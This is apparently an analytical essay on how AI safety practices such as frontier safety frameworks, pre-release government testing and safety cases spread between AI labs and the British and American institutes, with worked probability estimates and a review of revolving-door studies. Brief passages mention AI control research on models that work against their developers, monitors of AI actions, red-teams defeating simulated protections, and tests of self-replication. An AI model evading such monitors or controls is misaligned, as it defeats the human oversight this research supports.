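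Splitting the safeguard into parts changes the answer again. OpenAI and Microsoft's board looks like an independent case of the rule that a powerful model needs special approval before release. It counts as one case, although two companies ran it. None of the four is clearly an independent case of a public promise to stop training when protections fall behind.

The answer also depends on whose absence the evaluator is imagining. All of this weakens the case that frameworks would have come without ARC Evals, but it does not weaken the case that they would have come without Anthropic, and may strengthen it. ARC Evals had the idea, was explaining it to governments and was pitching it to companies, so the idea arose outside Anthropic, provided that ARC Evals did not get it from the company. However, ARC Evals had only outlined the practice. Some company had to be the first to adopt it, and in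 September 2023 Anthropic was the only one that had.

### Later adopters as a check

Nine more companies have published frameworks since the first three: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Some of them have little connection to the people around ARC Evals and Anthropic, so their frameworks might show what general pressure achieves without personal ties.

They are not independent of one another, because they all signed the Seoul commitments, which are a common source. But the commitments also provide something that was missing for the first four: a list of companies that made the same promise and did not all keep it. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung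 had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks.

The table below groups the 20 companies by whether they have worked with METR on trial risk assessments and whether they answered the British request in October 2023. Five have worked with METR (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), and six answered the request. The last column counts frameworks with capability thresholds, which are central to the original idea. METR found them in only nine of the 12 frameworks.

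| Signatories | Number | Published a framework | Included capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with METR | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Did not work with METR | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Answered the 2023 British request | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Did not answer it, or did not get it | 14 | 6 | 3 |

If working with METR had nothing to do with publishing, there would be only about a 5% chance that all five partners were among the 12 publishers. But the British request fits the results just as well, because the six companies that answered it were METR's five partners and Microsoft. The partners are also among the largest developers, with the most dangerous models and the most people to write policies, and METR may have chosen some of them because they already had policies. These data can't distinguish between these explanations.

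Pressure without close ties seems to have produced weaker imitations. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia all published frameworks, but METR found no capability thresholds in any of them. Cohere's framework covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Companies under a general obligation to publish a safety document seem to have written one that suited them. If a safety framework must require protections to increase with dangerous capabilities, these three companies may not be adopters.

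The other frameworks show some borrowing. Anthropic's first policy introduced its list of dangers with "Our current understanding suggests at least" and a number. Magic, a smaller company, introduced its own list with the same six words and a different number, and used ARC Evals' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for one of the dangers. Microsoft rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did, and both companies' critical level for weapons involves helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". The four ratings are common in computer security, so they are weak evidence of borrowing. The phrase about novel threats is harder to explain without contact between the two companies, which shared a safety board.

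This could have happened without anyone changing jobs, because Magic's staff could have read Anthropic's policy on its website. It still affects the count. Of the 14 signatories outside the British request, three published thresholds. One of them, Magic, seems to have used Anthropic's text, which leaves G42 and xAI. METR notes that xAI, unlike most of the others, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, so xAI's design, at least, looks like its own.

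Two companies out of 14 is a low rate for a supposedly inevitable safeguard, but the comparison is harsh on the inevitability view because several of the 14 build less capable models than OpenAI or Google DeepMind do and had less reason to write thresholds for abilities their models lacked. The low rate is better evidence of how much a promise made at a summit helps an idea spread than of what Google DeepMind would have done in 2024 if ARC Evals had never existed.

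We will learn even less from new adoptions, because California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice expects its signatories to define risk tiers by what models can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies that write their first framework now may be doing so only because they have to. GovAI and Anthropic both point out that the 2023 frameworks helped shape those laws, so the obligation can itself be traced partly to Christiano and ARC Evals.

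## Worked case on government testing of AI models

Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test advanced AI models before release, and by the end of August 2024 leading companies had promised both institutes access. Two judgments about the institutes depend on where their testers gained their expertise. The first is that the two governments adopted the same safeguard separately, which would suggest that official testing was coming whoever worked on it. The second is that the institutes are an outside check on the companies, as they seem to be because they neither build nor sell the models they test.

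### How Britain staffed its institute

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British team in June 2023, the department responsible for it had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Technology Secretary. The team had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024) and more than 30 in May (AI Security Institute, *Our fourth progress report*, 2024). The leaders' careers are the best documented.

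| Person | Earlier work | Role at the institute | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford, where he kept his post | Research director | By September 2023 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer by May 2024, later vice-chair | Joined October 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Research director, later chief scientist | Started April 2024, announced his departure in 2026 |
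| Chris Summerfield | Oxford, with a long collaboration with DeepMind | Research director for societal impacts | Announced February 2024 |
| David Krueger | Academia | Helped to set up the team | Six months, ending by February 2024 |

On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become vice-chair of the institute and security advisor to the AI Taskforce (a different body from Hogarth's original team, despite the name), and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The record should lower her power over the institute's testing from deciding to advising, rather than show her leaving government, as a list of full-time jobs would.

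Irving had led teams working on language model alignment at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024. In 2026 he announced that he would soon leave the institute, for family reasons, to start a non-profit for alignment research near San Francisco. He will continue to advise the institute.

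A record of staff moves based only on announcements would be wrong about Rumman Chowdhury. The government named her as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 Hogarth was writing that the two sides would find other ways to work together.

### Whether the institute had already decided to test

Hogarth reported in February 2024 that testing before release had already begun, so Irving cannot have introduced it by taking up his post. Leung had been there for four months by then, so the dates do not rule her out. But a month before she arrived, the Taskforce had announced its partnership with ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release.

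A remark by Hogarth also points to selection. He said that in July 2023, when he and Rajkumar were first hiring, a possible recruit doubted that they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth was therefore looking for researchers of that kind before he had any, and he hired Leung and Irving for a job he had already defined.

Companies had invited outside testers in before the British Taskforce existed, and one of those testers gave the Taskforce its first help, so the idea of outside testing did not start there. It probably reached the Taskforce through a partnership and an advisory board, with the job moves coming later.

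The evidence on the form of the tests is more mixed. The institute planned work in four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber threats), effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of a model's safeguards. The work on autonomous systems included checking whether a model could replicate itself, which was ARC Evals' speciality. The research on society, which looked at how people use AI at home and at work, has no counterpart in ARC Evals' outline of a framework. Summerfield led it from outside the companies, but he had been working with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, so this research also had ties to a lab.

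Leung scores highly on both knowledge and power for this safeguard. She helped organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous abilities while she was at OpenAI, and she later ran the institute's technical work. But nobody seems to have published evidence that the institute's tests include a feature that only OpenAI had used, so an evaluator can say only that she could have carried OpenAI's methods to the institute.

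### The American institute and its agreements

The American institute took fewer of its leaders from AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked in the White House, became its first director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. According to FedScoop, the people who joined them in April included Paul Christiano, who came from ARC and, before that, OpenAI; Mara Quintero Campbell, who moved from another part of the Commerce Department; Adam Russell, who ran the AI division of an institute at the University of Southern California; and Rob Reich, a professor of political science.

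That August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to their major new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the access applied both before and after public release, and that the memoranda were not legally binding.

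Readers could easily credit Christiano with these agreements because he had worked for OpenAI and had been a trustee of Anthropic until that April. If the first two signatories had been picked at random from the nine companies that made the promise at Bletchley, the chance of getting OpenAI and Anthropic would have been 1 in 36.

But the pair was hardly random, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had some of the most capable models. Two companies picked at random from those three would be OpenAI and Anthropic a third of the time. Both had also let ARC test their models before, so they knew the procedure. And it was Kelly who oversaw the agreements, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left in February 2025.

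A later round fits general pressure better. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements too. Kelly had been gone for 15 months, and Christiano has no recorded job or board seat at any of the three. (He was still an adviser at the American body, so he may have helped.)

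### Two institutes, fewer than two cases

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed an agreement that their institutes would work "interoperably" on testing, standards and research. The next month the AI Security Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the Americans. It also announced a partnership with Canada's institute that would create routes for secondments. Because the secondments were only planned, an evaluator should not record a carrier of ideas between Britain and Canada until they can name someone who moved.

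The British and American institutes had personal connections before their agreement. Christiano had sat on the Taskforce's advisory board before he joined the American institute. He had also worked with Irving at OpenAI, where the two of them and Dario Amodei wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge the answer more easily. Irving became the British institute's research director and Christiano became the American institute's head of AI safety within weeks of each other, and Amodei runs Anthropic.

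Under the assumptions used for the two-week rule, two independent adoptions would favour general pressure by about 7 to 1, so an evaluator who started with even odds would put its probability at 88%. If there is instead a 25% chance that Britain's decision depended on ARC Evals or on people from the labs, and a 75% chance that the American decision depended on the British one or on the same people, the ratio falls to about 2.1 to 1 and the probability to 68%. The 25% is a generous assumption about Britain's independence, based on Hogarth having started to recruit before the partnership with ARC Evals became public. If the chance of dependence is 75% for both countries, the probability falls to 58%.

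Even that may be too high, because the count includes only governments that built something. Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration at Bletchley, and most of them had no body testing frontier models the following summer. Many also had no frontier developer to test, so their lack of a testing body is only weak evidence against general pressure.

### Where safety cases came from

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice is much older than the AI companies. British regulators have long required nuclear plant operators to write safety cases, and the government extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it. A civil servant could have suggested the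 method to the institute without meeting anyone from an AI lab.

Irving, who did most to establish safety cases at AISI, came from DeepMind. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute started its Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived, and that safety cases took up about 80% of his technical advising at first. He had the power to introduce the practice, but it's unclear whether he learned it at DeepMind. He doesn't describe writing safety cases there, and anyone could read about the nuclear and oil industries' experience with them.

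The safety case format came from older industries, but Irving brought part of the content from a lab. In 2025 the institute published a sketch of a safety case for an AI system trained through debate, a method he had helped to invent. Few organisations would choose debate for this purpose on their own, so the institute's choice comes close to proving that he carried the idea there. It traces one strand of the institute's work back to OpenAI in 2018.

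The institute then changed the practice in ways that drew little from either source. It split the Safety Case Team into several teams because the available evidence differs so much between risks. Developers largely agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have defences in place, so the institute can attack those defences and report what happens. Developers have no such agreement about AI systems escaping human control, so researchers studying that risk had to invent both the defence and the attack, with one team simulating protections and another trying to defeat them.

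Companies later took up safety cases as well. Anthropic's revised policy of October 2024 called for written assessments of a model's abilities and safeguards, and the company said that safety cases in high-reliability industries had inspired the process. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework so that it would release a model with certain dangerous abilities only if a company body found the safety case adequate. It is unclear whether the companies got the idea from the institute. The revisions came six and ten months after Irving started, and Google DeepMind's staff included his former colleagues. But Anthropic credited the older industries, and other researchers were recommending safety cases for AI throughout 2024. An evaluator would need correspondence between the institute and the companies to conclude much more.

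Methods from AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developer, may also have spread from the institute to AI developers. According to *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had such protections in place when the institute began its research on control. OpenAI and Anthropic now both run monitors that review what their AI systems have done. Irving is pleased about this but doesn't claim that the institute caused it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that published on control in December 2023, is a plausible common source for all three organisations, and at least one of the Taskforce's early researchers had worked there.

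Software may be the easiest transfer to check. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its platform for testing AI models, for free. A company that runs its tests with Inspect is using the institute's work whether or not anyone changed jobs, and Inspect would appear in the company's test code.

### Whether former lab staff can check the labs

Irving argues in *Reflections on AISI* that the companies' safety work tends to fall "within a fairly narrow space of available strategies". Companies concentrate on what they can do better than anyone else, such as research that needs the largest training runs or full access to a model's internals, and their staff come to see this research as the important part. He also blames cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". Outside organisations could pursue the strategies that companies neglect, and he thinks some of these might be needed.

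He includes himself in the criticism. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because he assumed the best research had to happen inside a company. He now calls that a "bad take". People who move between organisations can therefore bring blind spots as well as skills, and may take time in the new post to notice them. His own view may be biased, since he helped lead an independent institute and was about to found another independent organisation. Still, few people have held senior safety posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a government body, and his willingness to admit his own mistake adds some credibility.

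A second test is less useful when the testers share a blind spot with the company. Suppose that a company's own tests miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and that the institute's tests do too. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each side's errors come from a shared assumption, both miss it about 11% of the time. The institute's test still nearly halves the risk of a miss, but that is a much smaller reduction than a reader would expect from two separately funded organisations.

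The institute should not count as a separate adopter of practices that the labs already had when its staff left them, just as Anthropic should not for safeguards that OpenAI had by early 2021. It can count as one for practices that the labs lacked, such as monitoring untrustworthy models in 2024, even where the researchers once worked for a lab. Irving's change of mind suggests that the institute becomes more independent the longer its staff stay.

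Independent judgement also requires access to the models, which the companies control. Hogarth published praise for the institute from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Their goodwill made early testing possible, but a company that can end the testing has some influence over its testers, wherever they worked before.

### The American body after its founders

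In 2026 the American body lost two directors and its public voice, which gives a partial test of whether practices outlast the people who brought them. The changes began in April, when Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was about to take over as director. Accounts of what happened differ. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, Burns's time at Anthropic led the government to reject someone who could have brought practices from the labs. An evaluator who counts only completed moves would miss this case.

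Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. There was still no permanent leader on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

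The body had stopped publishing by then. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the body to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. The Journal expected testing to continue internally. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the body publish again and pointed to its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

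The parts of the practice fared differently.

| Part of the practice | After Kelly left in February 2025 | After the order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with companies | Three more companies signed in May 2026 | New voluntary framework, which the White House has not published |
| Testing | Continued | Expected to continue, with no public results |
| Published findings | Reports on DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026 | Stopped |

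Kelly's agreements and the practice of publishing both continued after her departure, a change of president and a change of name. This is some evidence that the practices had become established, but it is limited because Christiano, who had brought the most testing experience, was on the staff throughout.

Publication ended because people with more authority stopped it, and Fall was still in charge in June, so this doesn't show that a practice ends when the person who brought it leaves. One of those who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who worked elsewhere in government. Under an exposure score based on the body's own employees, he would count as having no power over its publications.

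Testing has also spread to other agencies. According to Senator Budd's office, the June order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The order also invited companies to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. Some officials believed a new group was getting work that the existing body already did, according to the Journal's sources. In this case, testing may have spread by presidential order, without depending on any particular person.

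It will be hard to find out how much of the old method survived the transfer. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot look for details it shares with the 2024 agreements.

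Staff may also take the method with them. Under a plan that Reuters relayed in October, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the body six months earlier. By November, two former officials told the Associated Press, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will lead to findings being altered or buried for political reasons, while others hope it will bring the body more influence and money. It also means that people can start to serve a new organisation without a change of employer or an announcement, so a record of moves may miss them.

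Britain may soon provide a better test of whether these practices outlast the people who shaped them. In 2026 Irving and Leung both gave up full-time work at the British institute they helped to build, which has about eight times the American body's budget of $10 million a year. The practices will have outlasted them if the institute's safety cases and pre-release tests continue under leaders who never worked at a lab. The test will still be imperfect, because Leung remains as vice-chair and Irving as an adviser.

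## Deciding who gets the credit

Suppose the institute's last internal draft before Joan Pettit arrived provides for testing but has no compulsory wait, and her colleagues agree that she added it. Alder, Pettit, the institute, and the community that trained and funded people like her can all claim credit for the wait. All four claims can be true, because each compares what happened with a different version of what might have happened instead.

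### Four claims to one rule

Alder's staff did the hard part. They worked out how long outside testers need, won approval for the rule over the objections of colleagues who wanted to release sooner, and learned which parts failed by running it. Pettit learned all this while working there. Alder's share of the credit depends partly on what the institute would have adopted if Alder had never developed the rule. Its claim is strong for know-how that takes a frontier model and a large team to acquire, but weak for an idea that anyone could have read in a paper.

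Pettit can reply that Alder published its rule in January and the institute still had no waiting period until she argued for one. Most people who leave a company probably change little at the next one. How much credit she deserves depends on what the institute would have done if she had stayed at Alder, which mostly depends on who would have got the job instead.

The institute created the post and let its holder write the protocol. She could have spent the same months as a junior analyst writing memos that nobody read. In *Going Into Government*, Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021) give a real example of an employer investing in a role. President Obama created the post of Chief Technology Officer and built a new office with substantial resources around it, which they think helped attract good people from technology companies. To judge the institute's claim, an evaluator has to ask what would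 have happened if the institute had not created the post, or had given its holder no power over testing.

The community argues that somebody had to pay for people to develop the skills before any employer could hire them. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants to ARC, for example, came before any company had published a frontier safety framework. The claim depends on whether anyone able to do the work would have been available without that support. But a community has no clear boundary, so it can take credit for nearly everything its members do. It is better to test one act that might not have happened, such as a grant or a workshop.

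Which of the four to use depends on what the evaluator is deciding. A donor considering another training grant needs to know what the last one added. A government deciding whether to pay more for lab staff needs to know what the post added, and Pettit needs her own figure if she is choosing between two jobs. The evaluator should settle on a unit before calculating anything, since it would be easy to pick the most flattering one afterwards.

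### If someone else would have come

Suppose that the institute has an 80% chance of adopting the wait within a year if it has a carrier and a 30% chance if it does not. Pettit's move seems to have added 50 points. But if she had stayed at Alder, the institute would still have had a vacancy, and half the time it would have filled it with another carrier. Its chance of adopting the wait without her is therefore

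*0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%*

and her move added 25 points. In general, a move adds

*(1 − r) × (p₁ − p₀)*

where *r* is the chance that another carrier would have come, *p₁* is the chance of adoption with a carrier, and *p₀* is the chance without one.

This assumes that the replacement would have been just as persuasive and would have arrived on the same day. If the replacement had only a 60% chance of getting the wait adopted, the figure without Pettit falls to 45% and her move added 35 points. If the replacement was equally persuasive but arrived six months later, the move added about 34 points, assuming the monthly chances are constant. If Alder tests less carefully since she left, the evaluator should also subtract that loss.

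Estimating *r* is the hard part. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of people who headed 50 American federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 and found that about 69% had worked in the private sector first. So a government that loses one recruit from industry can often find another, but few of the alternatives will know a particular safeguard. For example, when the American body lost Collin Burns, a former lab researcher, it replaced him with a former Energy Department official. The best evidence is the shortlist for the post, if the evaluator can get access to it.

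The chance of a replacement reduces a person's credit, but it may not reduce their former employer's, because the replacement could have come from the same employer. Suppose there was a 50% chance that someone else would have taken Pettit's place, made up of a 30% chance that it would have been a colleague from Alder and a 20% chance that it would have been someone at another company trained by the same community. Without Alder, the institute would have had only a 20% chance of a carrier.

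| Party removed | Chance that the institute still gets a carrier with power | Chance that it adopts the wait | Points the party added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | 50% | 55% | 25 |
| Alder | 20% | 40% | 40 |
| The community | 0% | 30% | 50 |
| The post's authority | 0% | 30% | 50 |

The last column adds up to 165 points, though the chance of adoption was never more than 80%. This happens because several parties were each necessary for the same gain, so removing any one of them destroys much of it. Larger parties get more credit because fewer replacements lie outside them.

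These figures overlap, so a prize committee can't use them to divide a fixed sum. Economists often handle such problems with the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. If Alder and Pettit were both indispensable for a gain of 50 points, each would get 25. That is a reasonable way to share a prize but a poor guide to what to do next, since losing either party would still eliminate the whole gain.

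### Staff who leave in protest

A former employer's claim to credit is awkward when the employer drove the person out. Suppose Alder's managers drop the compulsory wait, and Pettit resigns over the decision and takes the rule to the institute. She would have stayed if they had kept the wait, so their decision caused the institute's rule as surely as her arguments did. A careless evaluator could therefore credit Alder with spreading a safeguard that it had abandoned.

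The solution is to judge Alder's acts separately. Developing the rule earns credit for whatever Pettit could not otherwise have brought. The evaluator also has to count all the effects of dropping it. Suppose dropping the rule raised the institute's chance of having the wait by 25 percentage points, after allowing for replacements, but cut Alder's own chance of still having it a year later from 90% to 40%. If the two rules matter equally, the decision caused a net loss of 25 points.

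(If the institute's rule covers every company and Alder's covers one, the total could be positive. The decision would then have done good by accident, which is no reason to praise the managers or to expect the next such decision to turn out well.)

The obvious real case is Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety, according to Fletcher and Khan. If OpenAI had satisfied them, they would probably have stayed, and Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Policy might never have existed. OpenAI can fairly claim some credit for the founders' skills and their habit of working together, but not much for the policy, which Anthropic attributed largely to ARC Evals.

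Crediting former employers for everything their staff do next would give a silly result here. Paul Christiano, who designed much of the framework idea, had worked at OpenAI too, so OpenAI would get credit for both the idea and its first adoption, though it had no such framework when these people left. The founders' departure also created another company building frontier models, and a full account of the departure's effects should include any harm from that.

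A workable rule is to credit the former employer with the practice as it stood when the person left, and to credit later additions to whoever made them. OpenAI therefore gets some credit for the British institute's work on debate, even though Geoffrey Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind.

### Capture or expertise

People also dispute whether a government's adoption of a lab's practice shows anything beyond the lab's influence. Some critics see capture, in which an industry shifts public decisions towards its own interests. Others see a state gaining knowledge it could not have got any other way.

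Several features of AI favour regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names rapid innovation, the gap in knowledge between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture doesn't require corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. A 2025 paper by Yew and Judge, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), has the subtitle "How 'AI Safety' is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight". On that view, a government that copies a lab's safeguard may be accepting a substitute for stricter rules.

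Campaigners also worry about officials moving from government to AI labs. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 such hires at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic, and warns a future Democratic administration against returning them to senior posts. It lists the hires alongside the companies' lobbying budgets but does not trace any rule change to one of them. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) reports that Heims and Moxon argued in 2024 that a claim of capture needs evidence of how private influence changed a regulator's decision. Process tracing requires the same kind of evidence for a claim about a carrier.

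The best argument for the expertise view comes from Hübert and colleagues, who built a mathematical model of an insider joining government. In the model, an interest group and a government want different policies, but both want the policy to work well. A government that can't write a good policy itself has to accept the group's draft, which lets the group tilt the content its own way. When an insider joins the government, it can more easily write good policy itself, so the group loses bargaining power. The insider may take the job even though she shares the group's views, because she also cares about quality.

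Their opening example is healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, which crashed when it launched in 2013. Only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. Obama asked Todd Park, a technology entrepreneur who was by then Chief Technology Officer, to fix it. The British Taskforce began in a similar position.

The model assumes that the insider cannot change what the government wants. Hübert and colleagues state this assumption but make no claim about how often it is true. It is crucial because critics of capture fear that a director who hires five people from Alder will come to see testing as Alder does.

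### What studies of revolving doors found

Most of the evidence concerns officials who leave for the industry they oversee, and the clearest signs of bias come from decisions about their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million American patent applications to the examiners who judged them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The patents they granted to these firms received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that they approved weaker applications. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area, where they might have hoped to work, and the favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring.

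Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found something similar among credit analysts at private rating agencies. Compared with other agencies' ratings, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not the ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation. The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. Elisabeth Kempf, in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), estimated that ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate when an analyst's chance of being hired by an underwriting bank rose by one standard deviation, though she also found signs of capture.

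*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found a different pattern in about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. When enforcement was strict, slightly more regulators moved to the private sector, whereas fewer should have if they were trading leniency for jobs. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times. Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people join to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. They call their test naive, since movements of thousands of people can't rule out favours in individual cases.

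Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) came closer to a causal test in *Closing the Revolving Door*. American officials whose basic pay exceeds a threshold face limits on contacting their old agency for a year after leaving. In 33 agencies, a suspiciously large number of salaries were just below the threshold, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of the regulators there were keeping their pay down to avoid the limits. These agencies issued fewer and less costly rules. When the limits were extended to the Securities and Exchange Commission, its lawyers above the threshold had less to gain from leaving and brought more enforcement cases.

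These findings are a warning about institute staff who test a company's model while hoping to work there. They apply much less to Pettit, who went the other way. Research on people entering government is thinner and also confusing. Hübert and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Gormley as evidence that regulators from industry favour their old industry, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that the Federal Communications Commission had no such bias.

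Newer studies of people moving from industry into regulatory agencies mostly find little harm. In Duchin and Wang's data, agencies brought 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads with private-sector experience, and wrote more complex rules. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, studied 185 executives at 13 European bank supervisors, almost 40% of whom had worked in finance. Appointing a former financier generally did not affect banks' share prices. But in 19 cases the appointee had worked for a bank under the supervisor's authority, and those banks' shares rose briefly, probably because investors expected closer access.

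The 2023 version of the paper linked former financiers on supervisors' boards to lower bank capital and faster growth, which the researchers took as a sign of leniency. The 2026 version reports little evidence of either effect and warns that its estimates are imprecise. A new AI institute that depends on voluntary access also lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and long-established rules, so its staff's old loyalties could matter more.

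### Counting a government as an adopter

On both views, the practice came from the lab, and an evaluator cannot count a government as an independent source of details that its recruits brought with them. The views differ on whether the government would have acted at all, and on that question the numbers are less striking than the argument implies.

Under the assumptions used for the two-week rule, one independent adoption favours general pressure by about 2.7 to 1. Someone who believes in capture might put a 90% chance on the government's decision having depended on the labs, which cuts the ratio to about 1.06. Someone who believes in expertise might say 25%, because officials chose to build an institute before looking for staff, and the ratio is then about 1.8. Starting from even odds, the first evaluator would give general pressure a 51% probability and the second 65%, so one government's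 adoption leaves the question largely open on either view.

The two views differ more on what the adoption shows about the rule's quality. If the institute's officials understood the alternatives and chose Alder's rule, their choice is some evidence that the rule is good, although they may share Alder's blind spots. If they took the only draft on offer, the adoption mainly shows that Alder found the rule acceptable. One way to check is to ask whether the government requested anything that companies had reason to resist. British officials did so in their 2023 guide when they asked companies to tell governments if a model reached a danger threshold.

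Capture can also make a carrier's contribution negative even when the chance of adoption rises. Suppose the institute would have a 30% chance of writing a six-week wait without Pettit, and an 80% chance of writing Alder's two-week wait with her. The expected wait falls from 1.8 weeks to 1.6. An evaluator who asked only whether the institute adopted a wait would credit her with raising the chance by 50 percentage points, or 25 after allowing for a replacement, even though her move left models with slightly less testing on average.
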